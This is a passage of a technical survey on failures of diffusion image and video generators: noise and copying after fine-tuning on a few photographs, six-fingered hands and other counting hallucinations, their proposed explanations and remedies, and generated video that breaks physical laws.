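The researchers explain both the noise and the copying with a simple model of a network fine-tuned on one picture, $x'$. They treat the network's output as if every clean picture $x_0$ came from a bell curve centred on that picture, with standard deviation $\sigma_1$:

$$x_0\sim\mathcal{N}(x',\sigma_1^2)$$

A noisy picture is still the usual mixture, $x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$. Its mean is therefore $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x'$, its variance is $\bar\alpha_t\sigma_1^2+1-\bar\alpha_t$, and its covariance with the clean picture is $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\sigma_1^2$. When two quantities follow a joint bell curve, the best estimate of one is its own mean plus a correction. The correction is the covariance divided by the other quantity's variance, times the distance of the other quantity from its mean. The network's estimate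 of the clean picture is then

$$\hat{x}_0=x'+k\,(x_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x'),\qquad k=\frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\sigma_1^2}{\bar\alpha_t\sigma_1^2+1-\bar\alpha_t}$$

The term in brackets is the difference between the noisy picture and the training picture, including the noise, and $k$ sets how much of that difference remains.

If $\sigma_1$ is zero, $k$ is also zero, and the estimate is an exact copy of the training picture whatever the input. As $\sigma_1$ grows without limit, $k$ approaches $1/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ and the estimate approaches $x_t/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, so the network only rescales its input and removes none of the noise.

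Wu, Zhang and colleagues estimated $\sigma_1$ at about 4.8 after 1,000 iterations of DreamBooth. With that value, the formula gives $k\approx1.05$ near the end of generation, when $\bar\alpha_t$ is about 0.9, so the noise passes straight through. Once $\sigma_1$ has dropped to 0.1, $k$ is only 0.09.

A pretrained model also covers a wide range of pictures, yet it doesn't usually leave noise in its images. The paper attributes this to the vast number of centres in the model's bell curves. For almost any noisy input, one centre is close by and the bracket is nearly zero. Fine-tuning produces noise because it reduces the centres to a few photographs while $\sigma_1$ is still large. Later $\sigma_1$ shrinks too, and the model produces copies of the photographs instead of noise.

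To test the idea, the researchers first gave the networks a flat grey picture without noise. The base model left it almost unchanged, but networks fine-tuned on one or five photographs turned it into a close likeness of a training photograph. The researchers then added extra noise to a small region of a lightly noised training picture. The base model removed the extra noise, but the fine-tuned network left noisy patterns behind. These results support the general account more than the exact formula, since a real network is not a bell curve and the researchers had to infer $\sigma_1$ from its outputs.

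### The Bayesian remedy

To widen what the network learns, Wu, Zhang and colleagues turned it into a Bayesian neural network, which holds a bell curve for each parameter in place of a single number. At every training step, the program draws a value

$$\theta=\mu_\theta+\sigma_\theta\,\epsilon_\theta$$

where $\epsilon_\theta$ is fresh random noise. It computes the denoising loss with the drawn values and updates both $\mu_\theta$ and $\sigma_\theta$. The network thus has to perform well over a range of nearby parameter values. To generate pictures, the program uses only the means $\mu_\theta$, so generation costs no more than before.

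They tested the remedy on 30 objects, with four to six photographs each, and on 30 celebrities, with five each. For every subject they generated 100 pictures from 25 prompts. They measured DINO similarity and also used Clip-IQA, which rates the quality of a picture without comparing it with another.

| Method and subject | Similarity, ordinary | Similarity, Bayesian | Quality, ordinary | Quality, Bayesian |
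|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamBooth, objects | 0.614 | 0.633 | 0.875 | 0.893 |
| DreamBooth, faces | 0.642 | 0.696 | 0.789 | 0.811 |
| LoRA, objects | 0.542 | 0.618 | 0.864 | 0.890 |
| LoRA, faces | 0.602 | 0.604 | 0.804 | 0.824 |

The gain of 0.019 for DreamBooth on objects is small but more than three times the standard deviation between runs. For LoRA on faces, the change in similarity is well within that variation. The pictures also became more varied and matched their prompts better for every method tested.

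The full Bayesian loss has a second term that penalises drift away from the base model. The researchers usually gave this term a weight of zero, so most of their gains come from the random draws alone. In that form, the method is close to adding adjustable noise to the parameters during training. It slows learning, and with only 100 steps per photograph it slightly reduced similarity. Applying the method only to the normalisation layers, about 0.02% of the parameters, used almost no extra memory and raised similarity on objects to 0.650.

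### Copying with hundreds or thousands of faces

Copying can also occur with much larger training sets. *Ambient Diffusion* (Daras, Shah and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which Somepalli and colleagues trained diffusion models on 300, 3,000 and 30,000 celebrity faces. The models trained on 300 or 3,000 faces blatantly copied training photographs.

Daras and colleagues repeated the 3,000-face test by fine-tuning DeepFloyd IF, a large pretrained model that works directly on pixels. They generated 10,000 faces and compared each with its nearest training photograph, again using DINO features. A similarity above 0.95 roughly meant the same person, and one below 0.75 typically meant unrelated faces. Ordinary fine-tuning often produced near-identical copies of training photographs.

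To prevent near-copies, the researchers deleted 80% of the pixels in each photograph before training. During training, the program deleted some of the remaining pixels, then scored the network on all the pixels that had survived the first deletion. The network can't distinguish the two kinds of gap, so it has to learn to fill both. The researchers saw no near-copies from this version, but the faces were lower quality. When they trained separate models from scratch on celebrity faces, the FID was 3.26 with intact pictures and 11.19 with 80% of the pixels missing.

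*Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models Through Thermodynamic Singularity* (2026) reports that after 50,000 passes through the training data, a model trained on 100 images generated only memorized samples, while one trained on 20,000 images generated no memorized samples. Each image was used equally often in both cases, so repetition alone doesn't explain the copying.

Copying can improve a generator's FID, since copies match the statistics of the training set. *FPAN* (2025), which describes adding noise to the numerical form of the captions during fine-tuning, found that FID at first got worse as the noise increased and overfitting declined. Someone who chose the model with the lowest FID could easily have chosen one that copied more.

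### What kind of fault each one is

Corruption and copying are opposite failures in how the model uses its noisy input. A corrupted picture keeps too much of the noise, while a copying model ignores the noise that should make each picture different. Neither is a false statement about the world, because a speckled picture of the right backpack is low-quality output and a copied photograph shows a real scene.

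A copied training image can still conflict with the request. If the user asks for the backpack on a beach and gets it on the floor where its owner photographed it, the picture is a hallucination even though it is perfectly sharp. A copied face may also mislead viewers, who can mistake a real person for an invented one. Plentiful training data doesn't rule out false content, since generators trained on many normal hands can still draw six fingers.

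The celebrity tests show that a closer likeness can come at the expense of following the prompt. OFT, which fine-tunes a network by rotating its existing weights, scored higher than LoRA on resemblance (a DINO similarity of 0.675 versus 0.602) but lower on how well the picture matched the prompt (0.164 versus 0.216).

Fine-tuning can also remove content that the base model would add without being asked. *APT* (2025) gives the example of a request for a photo of a backpack. A base model may show a person carrying the backpack, because photographs often do, but after fine-tuning on a few pictures it may show only the backpack.

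### Newer base models and LoRA

*Evaluating the Role of Great Pre-trained Diffusion Models in Few-shot Phase* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning only some key parameters as the standard way to avoid overfitting. LoRA, which trains small added matrices, follows the same principle. Soboleva, Alanov and colleagues (2025) found in *T-LoRA* that it doesn't prevent copying when there is only one photograph. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion XL on single photographs of 25 pets, toys and other subjects, and FLUX.1-dev on ten of those subjects. The generated images tended to repeat the photograph's pose and background.

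When the researchers raised the rank, or size, of the added matrices from 4 to 64 on Stable Diffusion XL, similarity to the subject rose slightly, from 0.890 to 0.901, while the match with the prompt fell from 0.250 to 0.232. At the higher rank, using more photographs improved the prompt score, which was 0.245 with two and 0.251 with three. Such controlled comparisons seem to be rare, since *Understanding LoRA Rank Trade-offs in Diffusion Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the relationship between rank and quality as poorly characterised.

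Soboleva and colleagues traced the copying to the noisiest training steps, where the network has to rebuild the photograph from almost pure noise and so learns its layout. When they trained only on the noisiest fifth of the steps, the model quickly memorised poses and backgrounds. Training only on the less noisy half gave the best match with prompts but lost the subject's shape and fine details.

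The researchers therefore kept all the steps but cut the rank to about half at the noisiest ones, letting it rise steadily as the noise decreased. They also initialised the matrices differently. With both changes, training on a single photograph gave a prompt score of 0.256, higher than ordinary LoRA achieved with three. In a user study, 71% of judgements favoured the new method for matching the prompt. Ordinary LoRA won 61% of the judgements on which picture showed the subject more accurately, which the researchers attribute to its copying.

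By contrast, *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes memorization by LoRA as relatively weak under standard training. The researchers had to repeat selected images in the training data to produce memorization reliably. The two findings are compatible because fine-tuning on one photograph is the extreme case of repetition.

*From Gist to Verbatim* (Saglietti, Giammanco and colleagues, 2026) examined how a model learns to copy a picture. The researchers froze Stable Diffusion 2.1 and trained only eight short lists of numbers that steered it towards a single picture. The generated pictures first took on the target's style, then its subject in varied poses and clothing. By training step 2,500, the model produced nearly the same picture whatever noise it started from. The error in overall content halved about 21 times sooner than the error in surface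 detail, or about 11 times sooner when the target was a real photograph.

Saglietti and colleagues trained 30 sets of numbers, each on one face, and tested whether these could identify the same people in new pictures. Accuracy rose to 80% partway through training, then fell towards the chance level of one in thirty as the model began to copy the training photographs. This is a reason to stop training early, when the model can reproduce the person but not yet the photograph. FLUX.2, the video generator CogVideoX and Stable Diffusion 2.1 fine-tuned with LoRA also learned general content before they produced exact copies.

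Copying from scarce data thus persists in newer base models and with LoRA. The evidence that the noisy stage persists is weaker. Wu, Zhang and colleagues report that it also occurs with LoRA and OFT, and their remedy improved results on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0 as well as 1.5. Saglietti and colleagues describe outputs going from likeness to copy with no noisy stage in between. That may be because their main experiment left the denoising network unchanged, but this can't explain their LoRA result. Neither they nor Soboleva and colleagues retrained most of a newer network, as DreamBooth does, so their experiments don't show whether doing so would produce the noise.

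## Six-fingered hands from models trained only on normal ones

Fine-tuning on a handful of photographs made Stable Diffusion produce noise or copies. Even a model trained on thousands of correct pictures can generate a sharp, original one that breaks a rule that held in all of them, such as the familiar hand with six fingers. In *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens by training models on pictures whose contents they had fixed in advance.

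### Three datasets with a fixed count

The simplest of their datasets has 30,000 images of white triangles, squares and pentagons on a black background. Each image contains at least one shape and never two of the same kind. Another 30,000 images, rendered with a game engine, show at least one of a mug, an apple and a clock on a wooden table, again with no object repeated. The last dataset has 5,050 photographs of hands, all with five fingers. The researchers removed any that were blurred or had visible defects.

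They call a generated picture $\hat{x}$ a counting hallucination if it is clear enough to count and the count breaks the rule:

$$\text{countable}(\hat{x})\;\wedge\;\Big(\exists c:\,N_c(\hat{x})\notin S_c\;\;\vee\;\;\sum_c N_c(\hat{x})=0\Big)$$

Here $N_c(\hat{x})$ is the number of objects of kind $c$ in the picture, and $S_c$ is the set of counts that occur in the training data, which are 0 or 1 for mugs and only 5 for fingers. The last term covers pictures with nothing in them. Requiring that the objects in a picture be countable separates hallucinations from low-quality output, such as a smeared hand whose fingers nobody could count.

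For hands, a classifier trained on 2,500 labelled examples picked out the pictures in which fingers could be counted, and a detector then counted the fingertips. Three people checked 500 pictures and found the classifier over 96% accurate and the detector over 99%. The detector doesn't distinguish thumbs from fingers, so a hand with two thumbs and three fingers is counted as normal. The true error rate for hands is therefore probably somewhat higher than the reported one.

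Fu and colleagues also varied the sampler, the procedure that uses the network's noise estimates to turn noise into a picture. The original sampler, DDPM, takes 1,000 small steps and adds a little fresh noise after each. DDIM adds no fresh noise, so the starting noise determines the picture. It can also skip most of the steps. A second-order sampler also adds no noise but follows the path from noise to picture more accurately on each step.

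| Sampler and steps | Shapes, wrong count | Objects, wrong count | Hands, wrong count | Hands, not countable | Wrong count among countable hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDIM, 25 | 3.5% | 10.0% | 13.0% | 18.1% | 15.8% |
| DDIM, 100 | 2.3% | 8.9% | 14.6% | 10.6% | 16.3% |
| Second-order, 25 | 3.8% | 8.2% | 14.5% | 9.3% | 16.0% |
| Second-order, 100 | 2.2% | 7.9% | 15.4% | 8.9% | 16.9% |
| DDPM, 1,000 | 0.6% | 5.0% | 10.8% | 2.4% | 11.0% |

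The last column divides the wrong counts by the share of hands that were clear enough to count.

### Why extra steps did not fix the hands

Going from 25 to 100 DDIM steps reduced the errors for shapes and objects, but the share of hands with the wrong number of fingers rose. Fu and colleagues suggest that the additional steps may amplify small local inconsistencies in pictures as complex as hands. But much of the rise occurred simply because fewer hands were too deformed to count, so more pictures could qualify as counting hallucinations. Among the countable hands, the error rate barely changed, from 15.8% to 16.3%.

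Fu and colleagues' analysis of samplers that add no fresh noise may explain why the rate didn't fall. They divide the error into three parts. The first arises because the starting noise may differ from the noise used in training, the second because the network's estimates may be wrong, and the third because the sampler takes separate steps along what should be a continuous path. Extra steps reduce only the third.

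The researchers also tested the effect of the starting noise by beginning from training pictures they had noised themselves. With 100 DDIM steps, this lowered the error rate for hands only slightly, from 14.6% to 14.3%, so most of the remaining error must come from the network's estimates or from what the sampler does with them. DDPM used the same network and had a clearly lower error rate, so the choice of sampler also matters.

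### A better FID with more wrong hands

Increasing DDIM sampling from 25 to 100 steps on hands improved FID from 29.9 to 25.2, even though the share of wrong counts rose. Across the sampler settings, FID closely followed the share of uncountable pictures, with every correlation above 0.88. Its linear correlation with wrong counts was positive for objects but negative for hands, so choosing the sampler with the best FID would have given good counts for objects but poor ones for fingers.

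This fits what FID measures, since a smeared hand changes the overall texture of a picture, while a well-drawn sixth finger looks much like the other five. But the correlations come from only a few sampler settings, so their change of sign matters more than their exact values.

Fu and colleagues repeated the test on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a large pretrained model, with ten prompts asking for a single hand. They counted only hands with six or more fingers as errors, because nobody outside the developer can inspect all the training pictures and a finger may easily be hidden in a real photograph. The number of steps and the type of sampler affected the errors in much the same way as in the controlled experiment.

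### Samples that land between two kinds of picture

In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion models on simple mixtures of bell curves, on shapes and on hands. A mode is a peak in the probability density, which corresponds to a common kind of training example. The models also generated samples between neighbouring modes, where there was no training data. The researchers attributed this "mode interpolation" to the network learning too smooth a version of the score function.

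Two narrow bell curves are enough to show the problem. Suppose that the data are single numbers, half of them from a bell curve centred on $+1$ and half from one centred on $-1$, each with standard deviation $\sigma=0.1$. Zero is ten standard deviations from both centres, so it practically never occurs. The true score function is

$$s(x)=\frac{\tanh(x/\sigma^2)-x}{\sigma^2}$$

A sample just to the right of zero should move towards $+1$, and one just to the left towards $-1$. The score therefore has to jump from about $-100$ to about $+100$ over a distance of roughly 0.05. Its slope at the midpoint is

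$$s'(0)=\frac{1/\sigma^2-1}{\sigma^2}=\frac{100-1}{0.01}=9{,}900$$

At the two peaks, the slope is only $-100$.

Now suppose that a network can't produce a slope steeper than $L$ at the midpoint. The closest it can come is a straight line, $s_\theta(x)=Lx$, which joins the true score further out, where $x=100/(L+100)$. A sample that follows the score, $dx/du=s_\theta(x)$, then moves away from the midpoint as

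$$x(u)=x_0\,e^{Lu}$$

It does so for $u=0.03$, long enough for a sample near a peak to move 95% of the way to that peak. The table shows where a sample that starts at 0.01 ends, and the ratio of the density at the midpoint to the density at the peak. For the limited network, integrating the score gives a ratio of $e^{-50L/(L+100)}$.

| Slope at the midpoint | Final position | Density at the midpoint relative to a peak |
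|---|---|---|
| 9,900 (true score) | 0.95 | $4\times10^{-22}$ |
| 100 | 0.20 | $1\times10^{-11}$ |
| 10 | 0.0135 | 0.01 |

With the true score, the sample ends half a standard deviation from $+1$. With a slope of 100, it stops at 0.20, eight standard deviations from the nearest valid centre, and every sample that starts within 0.025 of zero ends more than five standard deviations from both peaks. This example holds the score fixed, whereas in a real sampler it changes as the noise decreases.

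In images, the effect is easiest to see with simple shapes. One training image may have a triangle on the left and another a triangle on the right. A generated image that falls between the two can contain both triangles, each perfectly drawn. A sixth finger could arise in a similar way from two hands whose fingers are in slightly different places, though this is harder to demonstrate because nobody can list the modes of a hand dataset.

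Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026), in *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, tested the role of smoothness directly. They trained networks on three narrow bell curves and made the learned score smoother by penalising large network weights or by using less training data. Both changes put more samples between the peaks. They could only look for a correlation on hands. Networks with a larger score error produced more bad hands, but the error explained only 44% of the variation.

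They also derived a lower limit on the density that a network assigns to an invalid point $x$ at distance $\delta$ from the valid region:

$$p_\theta(x)\ge C\exp\!\left(-S\delta-\tfrac{L}{2}\delta^2\right)$$

$C$ is the smallest density on the edge of the valid region, $S$ is the largest size of the score, and $L$ is the fastest rate at which the score changes. A smoother score has a smaller $L$, which raises the lower bound on the density. A steeper score lowers the bound, but the actual density could stay well above it, so the claim that steeper scores reduce hallucinations depends on the experiments.

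### Whether a perfect score would be enough

Ashiq, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Why DDIM Hallucinates More Than DDPM*, argue that samples can get stuck between modes even if the score is exact. They analysed DDIM as a continuous process on a mixture of well-separated bell curves. In the late part of the process, a sample first moves to the line between the two nearest peaks and then travels along it. The midpoint of that line is an unstable balance point, like the top of a hill. The strength with which it repels a nearby sample depends on

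$$\lambda=\frac{\ell^2}{4\tilde\sigma^2}-1$$

where $\ell$ is the distance between the peaks and $\tilde\sigma^2$ is the variance of each bell curve, including the noise that remains.

For peaks at $+1$ and $-1$, $\lambda$ reaches $4/0.04-1=99$ at the end of the process, the same 99 that produced the slope of 9,900. Earlier, when $\tilde\sigma^2$ is still 0.5, $\lambda$ is only 1. Even the true score has a shallow slope while noise is high, and a sample that comes very close to the midpoint may not have time to move away once the score becomes steep.

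The proof shows that such a trap exists, but few samples can fall into it if everything else is exact. Ashiq and colleagues note that DDIM and DDPM have the same probability distributions in theory, so with a perfect score, perfect starting noise and continuous steps, both would reproduce the training distribution, which has almost nothing at the midpoint. For hallucinations to appear in practice, errors in the network must either put a noticeable number of samples near the trap or weaken the force that should remove them.

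DDPM's fresh noise can push a sample off the balance point. In an experiment with 25 bell curves on a grid, Ashiq and colleagues drew 100,000 samples from one trained network with each sampler, and DDIM left more samples between the peaks. This happened regardless of how many steps DDIM took, so skipped steps can't explain the difference. They also placed samples near midpoints with nine DDIM steps left. Samples within 15% of the peak-to-peak distance of a midpoint got stuck with DDIM, while DDPM freed many more of them. This explains the hand results well, where extra DDIM steps helped little and DDPM did best.

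### Too many ways to vary

Sobieski, Tivnan and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, instead studied how a finished picture can vary. Its local intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which it can change slightly and still be a picture the model could generate. A generated hand can turn, spread its fingers or change colour. If the model has also learned a direction in which the number of fingers changes, the dimension is too high, and samples that vary in this direction are anatomically wrong.

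The dimension can be estimated with the ordinary training loss. A program adds a tiny amount of noise to the finished picture and has the network estimate that noise. Where the noise moves the picture in an impossible direction, the network can recognise it as noise. Where the noise moves it in a permitted direction, the result looks like another valid picture, so the network misses it. Each permitted direction adds about 1 to the squared error, which gives

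$$\text{LID}(x_0)\approx\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2\quad\text{for small }t$$

Sobieski and colleagues generated 128 hands with DDIM-style sampling and had people mark the malformed ones. The malformed hands had a higher estimated dimension. They also made small random changes to each picture's starting noise 32 times, and malformed hands changed more than correct ones. The dimension separated malformed hands from correct ones better than this sensitivity or an earlier measure from Aithal and colleagues did. But the result depended heavily on the choice of $t$, and 128 pictures is a small sample.

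### Where the explanations agree and where they part

Both accounts hold that the fault can arise even when the training data are entirely correct, because the network's approximation extends to pictures that the data exclude. They are also more closely related mathematically than they look. Sobieski and colleagues show that lowering the estimated dimension moves a sample towards a peak of the density, where the score is zero and its slope is negative. In the two-peak example, the score is also zero at the midpoint, but its slope there is positive. The dimension estimate therefore tends to flag samples that fall between peaks.

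The explanations differ on what an invalid picture is. In mode interpolation, it lies between two valid kinds, so errors should become rarer as the kinds move further apart, and more common when training data are scarce or the network is forced to be smooth. Aithal and colleagues found fewer errors with wider gaps between bell curves, and experiments by Bhosale and colleagues support the other two predictions. If the argument about samplers is also right, adding a little noise late in the process should reduce errors, but taking finer DDIM steps should not.

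The dimension account doesn't require two valid neighbours. It predicts that bad samples are unusually sensitive to their starting noise, and that a picture with too few directions of variation is a copy of a training example. Other researchers had already linked a collapse in dimension to memorization. On this view, the copied backpacks in the previous section have too few directions of variation, and the six-fingered hands have too many.

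This account has difficulty explaining results on two-dimensional Gaussian data. Each cluster already spreads in both dimensions, so the model has no extra dimension to add, yet samples still land between the clusters. Sobieski and colleagues' remedy also works there, but they explain this by its attraction towards peaks, which is a mode interpolation explanation. Conversely, a hand may vary in so many ways that placing it "between two modes" does little to explain its sixth finger. The dimension estimate can at least be checked on a single hand without knowing the modes.

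A correct picture can also have a high dimension. In a model trained on varied pictures, a correct hand in front of an elaborate pattern may have as high a dimension as a six-fingered hand on a plain background. The prediction therefore works best when all the pictures are of one kind.

### Filtering and correcting samples

At any point during sampling, the network's noise estimate implies a guess about the finished picture. Aithal and colleagues noticed that this guess keeps changing late in the process for samples that turn out to be invalid. They measured its variance,

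$$\int_{t_1}^{t_2}\big\|\hat{x}_0(x_t)-\bar{x}_0\big\|^2\,dt$$

where $\hat{x}_0(x_t)$ is the guess at noise level $t$ and $\bar{x}_0$ is its average over the interval, and discarded samples with a high value. This trajectory-variance filter removed about 95% of hallucinations on toy data and about 80% on hands. It leaves the generator unchanged, so the user has to pay for the rejected pictures and for their replacements.

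Chandran, Anumasa and Liu (2025), in *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models*, changed the score itself by subtracting a small multiple of its second derivative during sampling, which makes the transition between modes steeper. Out of 100,000 samples, the number that landed between modes fell from 250 to 28 for bell curves on a line and from 1,627 to 365 for bell curves on a plane. On images of shapes, hallucinations fell from 6.0% to 2.1%, but blank images rose from 1.3% to 5.3%, so the share of good images stayed at about 92%.

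Bhosale and colleagues addressed smoothness during training. Their network also predicts the variance of each denoising step, which they use to estimate how sharply the score changes. They added a penalty that grows when the score changes too slowly and weighted it most heavily on the last, least noisy steps. Too strong a penalty interfered with the ordinary training loss and increased hallucinations again.

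Sobieski and colleagues correct samples during generation. Their method, Intrinsic Quenching, computes which change would most reduce a sample's estimated dimension and nudges the sample that way during a short, late part of the process. It leaves samples alone if their dimension is already low. Fu and colleagues instead trained a network, which they call a joint-diffusion model, to generate the hand together with its silhouette, reasoning that an outline is easier to get right.

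| Remedy | Shapes, before and after | Hands, before and after | Larger pretrained model, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score sharpening | 6.0% to 2.1% | no result | no result |
| Smoothness control, pixel model | 29.5% to 3.0% | 23.3% to 5.2% | no result |
| Smoothness control, latent model | 7.2% to 4.7% | 19.7% to 16.5% | no result |
| Intrinsic Quenching | 25.8% to 9.4% | 29.3% to 9.0% | Stable Diffusion XL: 77.1% to 53.1% |
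| Joint diffusion | no result | 16.0% to 9.7% | Stable Diffusion 1.5: 33.6% to 28.4% |

The rows are not comparable because the researchers used different networks, samplers and ways of judging a hand. The joint-diffusion figures for hands come from the second-order sampler at 50 steps, and those for Stable Diffusion 1.5 come from DDIM at 25 steps.

The gains are smaller in models closer to those people use. Most large image generators work on latents, and in a latent model smoothness control removed only about a sixth of the bad hands, compared with more than three quarters in the pixel model. Intrinsic Quenching cut the error rate on small pictures of human faces from 8.2% to 4.2%, but its improvement on animal faces was within the margin of error. For Stable Diffusion XL, Sobieski and colleagues searched for a prompt that reliably produced bad hands, so the 77.1% rate does not estimate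 how often they appear in everyday use. That rate comes from three people judging 64 images. The researchers also found no single setting that corrected every kind of error they tested.

Joint diffusion did worst on a pretrained model, Stable Diffusion 1.5. It lowered the share of hands with the wrong number of fingers at 25 and 50 steps but raised it at 100, from 36.3% to 41.5% with DDIM. It also produced more hands too malformed for their fingers to be counted. At 25 DDIM steps, the share of these hands rose from 0.6% to 9.5%, which raised the total share of failed pictures from 34.2% to 37.9%. On the smaller model, joint diffusion reduced both kinds of failure but worsened FID, from 23.4 to 32.1 in the setting shown in the table.

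Score sharpening has been shown to work only on toy data. Ashiq and colleagues recommend finishing a DDIM run with a few DDPM steps as a low-compute compromise, but the evidence for this also comes from bell curves. The only experiment that deliberately made a score smoother and measured the effect used bell curves too. For hands, the evidence that smoothness is a cause consists of the correlation and the success of a remedy designed to counter smoothness.

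### More data or a better decoder

The NExT-GPT paper blames bad output on the quantity of fine-tuning data and the quality of the base models. More data does help with counting errors. Bhosale and colleagues trained a model on 90,000 pictures of playing cards, generated 15,000 new cards, added the valid ones to the training set and repeated the process. After six rounds, the share of invalid cards had fallen from 8.0% to 1.1%. But this required a program that could recognise every invalid card, and such programs don't exist for most subjects. The researchers also used their smoothness penalty throughout, so the extra data may not account for all of the improvement.

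A large training set alone was much less effective. Fu and colleagues' 30,000 pictures of three plain shapes contained no violation of the rule, but the fast samplers still broke it in 2% to 4% of outputs. Bhosale and colleagues used 190,000 pictures of legal chess positions, yet 71% of the boards from a pixel model were illegal. There are at least $10^{44}$ legal positions, so no training set could cover more than a tiny part of them. A model has to infer the rules from examples, and the training loss measures how well it estimates noise, not whether a board is legal.

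Cleaner output can come with more hallucinations. When Fu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, a stronger base model, on the 5,050 hands, fewer than 1% of its pictures were too malformed for the fingers to be counted, but about 34% had the wrong number of fingers. The smaller model, pretrained only on celebrity faces, got the number wrong in 13% to 16% of its pictures with the same fast samplers. The two runs differed in more than the base model, so this doesn't prove that broader pretraining causes more errors.

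A better decoder is even less likely to fix the problem. The bell-curve experiments and the pixel models have no decoder, yet the pixel models still produced 23.3% bad hands in Bhosale and colleagues' tests. In a latent model, the diffusion network usually determines the number of fingers before the decoder runs, so an accurate decoder will draw six fingers if the latent describes six. The kind of latent can matter in other ways, since a latent model produced 11.7% illegal chessboards, compared with 71% for the pixel model.

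## Generated video that breaks physical laws

A generated video can be wrong even when every frame looks right, because objects must persist, keep their shape and stay solid from one frame to the next, and their motion must follow from what came before. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) describes a scene in which someone lowers a burning match into a glass of water. When the generator Runway Gen 3 continued the scene, each frame was sharp and realistic, but a candle appeared as the flame touched the water, and the match lit the candle.

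Object permanence is psychologists' term for knowing that a hidden object still exists. Infants have it by about three and a half months, according to research reviewed in *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026). Video generators still lose objects behind screens or make them reappear in impossible places. Zhang, Yu and colleagues built 150 kinds of animated test scene around such errors. In one, two marked boxes close over different objects, swap places and reopen, and each object has to reappear in its own box. In another, an object moves towards a barrier with a hole that may be too small for it.

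Automatic checks can miss these errors too. *GeCo* (2025) reports that optical flow, which follows pixels from frame to frame, fails when an object changes while hidden, because it has no visible pixels to follow. Comparing estimates of the scene's depth from before and after the object was hidden can reveal the change.

*When to Lock Attention* (Zeng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies the smoothed-score explanation of six-fingered hands to video. Motion also raises the question of whether a generator has learned the physical law behind a movement or only what such movements usually look like.

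### Learning motion from simulated balls

Outsiders don't know what a company's video generator was trained on, so Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained their own from scratch for *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*. The training clips came from a simple two-dimensional simulator, and each showed a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding without losing energy, or a ball moving sideways as it fell.

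The generator received the first three frames and produced the rest of a 32-frame clip. Three frames are enough to work out the speed. If $x_t$ is the ball's position in frame $t$, the law for constant speed is

$$x_{t+1}=2x_t-x_{t-1}$$

This holds at any speed, so a model that had learned it could continue a clip of a ball moving slower or faster than any in its training data.

A program then found each ball by its colour, computed its speed $\hat v$ and compared it with the speed $v$ in the simulator:

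$$e=\frac{1}{N|T|}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t\in T}\left|v_t^i-\hat v_t^i\right|$$

$N$ is the number of balls and $T$ is the set of frames in which they are fully visible. For motion at constant speed, the simulator's own clips had an error of 0.010, which is the best score one could expect from a generator.

The researchers trained the networks on up to 3 million clips and tested each one on new clips, some with sizes and speeds inside the training range and others with sizes or speeds outside it. *Programmatic Video Prediction Using Large Language Models* (2025) lists the errors for small networks (22.5 million parameters) and large ones (310 million).

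| Network and training clips | Constant speed, inside | Constant speed, outside | Collision, inside | Collision, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 30,000 | 0.022 | 0.435 | 0.027 | 0.187 |
| Small, 3 million | 0.015 | 0.288 | 0.023 | 0.153 |
| Large, 30,000 | 0.015 | 0.378 | 0.024 | 0.270 |
| Large, 3 million | 0.012 | 0.427 | 0.015 | 0.161 |

Inside the range, the large network came close to the best possible score. Outside it, its error for constant speed was about 36 times as high, and a still larger network with 456 million parameters did no better. Kang and colleagues conclude that scaling has little or even a negative effect outside the range, but their results are less uniform than this suggests. With 100 times as many clips, the large network's error on unfamiliar collisions fell by 40%, though it was still more than ten times its error on familiar ones.

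The researchers froze a pretrained autoencoder and confirmed that it could reproduce the clips accurately, so the errors came from the diffusion network, not the decoder.

### What the networks did with unfamiliar balls

In one experiment, the training clips contained only slow balls (speeds of 1.0 to 1.25) and fast ones (3.75 to 4.0). When a test ball started at a speed in between, the network tended to speed it up or slow it down until it resembled one of the two groups. Narrowing the gap between the two speed ranges fixed most of these errors. In collisions, errors were likewise small when training examples surrounded the combination of speeds, and large when the combination fell outside the range of those examples.

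Another network was trained on clips of fast balls that moved either left or right but never changed direction. Given a slow ball, it sometimes reversed the ball's direction partway through the clip. A network trained only on left-to-right motion did not do this.

Kang and colleagues also trained a network on red balls and blue squares, then tested it on blue balls and red squares. In all 1,400 test clips, it turned blue balls into squares right after the opening frames and red squares into balls. Tests with other pairs of features showed that the network prioritised colour, then size, speed and shape. A network that gives shape the lowest priority will easily let an object change into something else, which may be one reason commercial generators have trouble keeping shapes stable.

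More varied data helped when the test only recombined familiar things. Each scene had a red ball and four of eight kinds of object, such as bars and jars, which gives 70 combinations. The researchers held back ten for testing and had people mark the clips that looked physically wrong.

| Combinations in training | Training clips | Wrong clips, new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 million | 67% |
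| 30 | 3 million | 18% |
| 60 | 6 million | 10% |

A smaller network trained on all 60 combinations got 24% wrong, so network size mattered as well. The number of clips rose with the number of combinations, so this experiment can't separate their effects. The researchers credit the variety, and the experiment with missing speeds supports them, because filling in part of the gap helped even though the total number of clips stayed the same.

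### How Physics-IQ scores a filmed event

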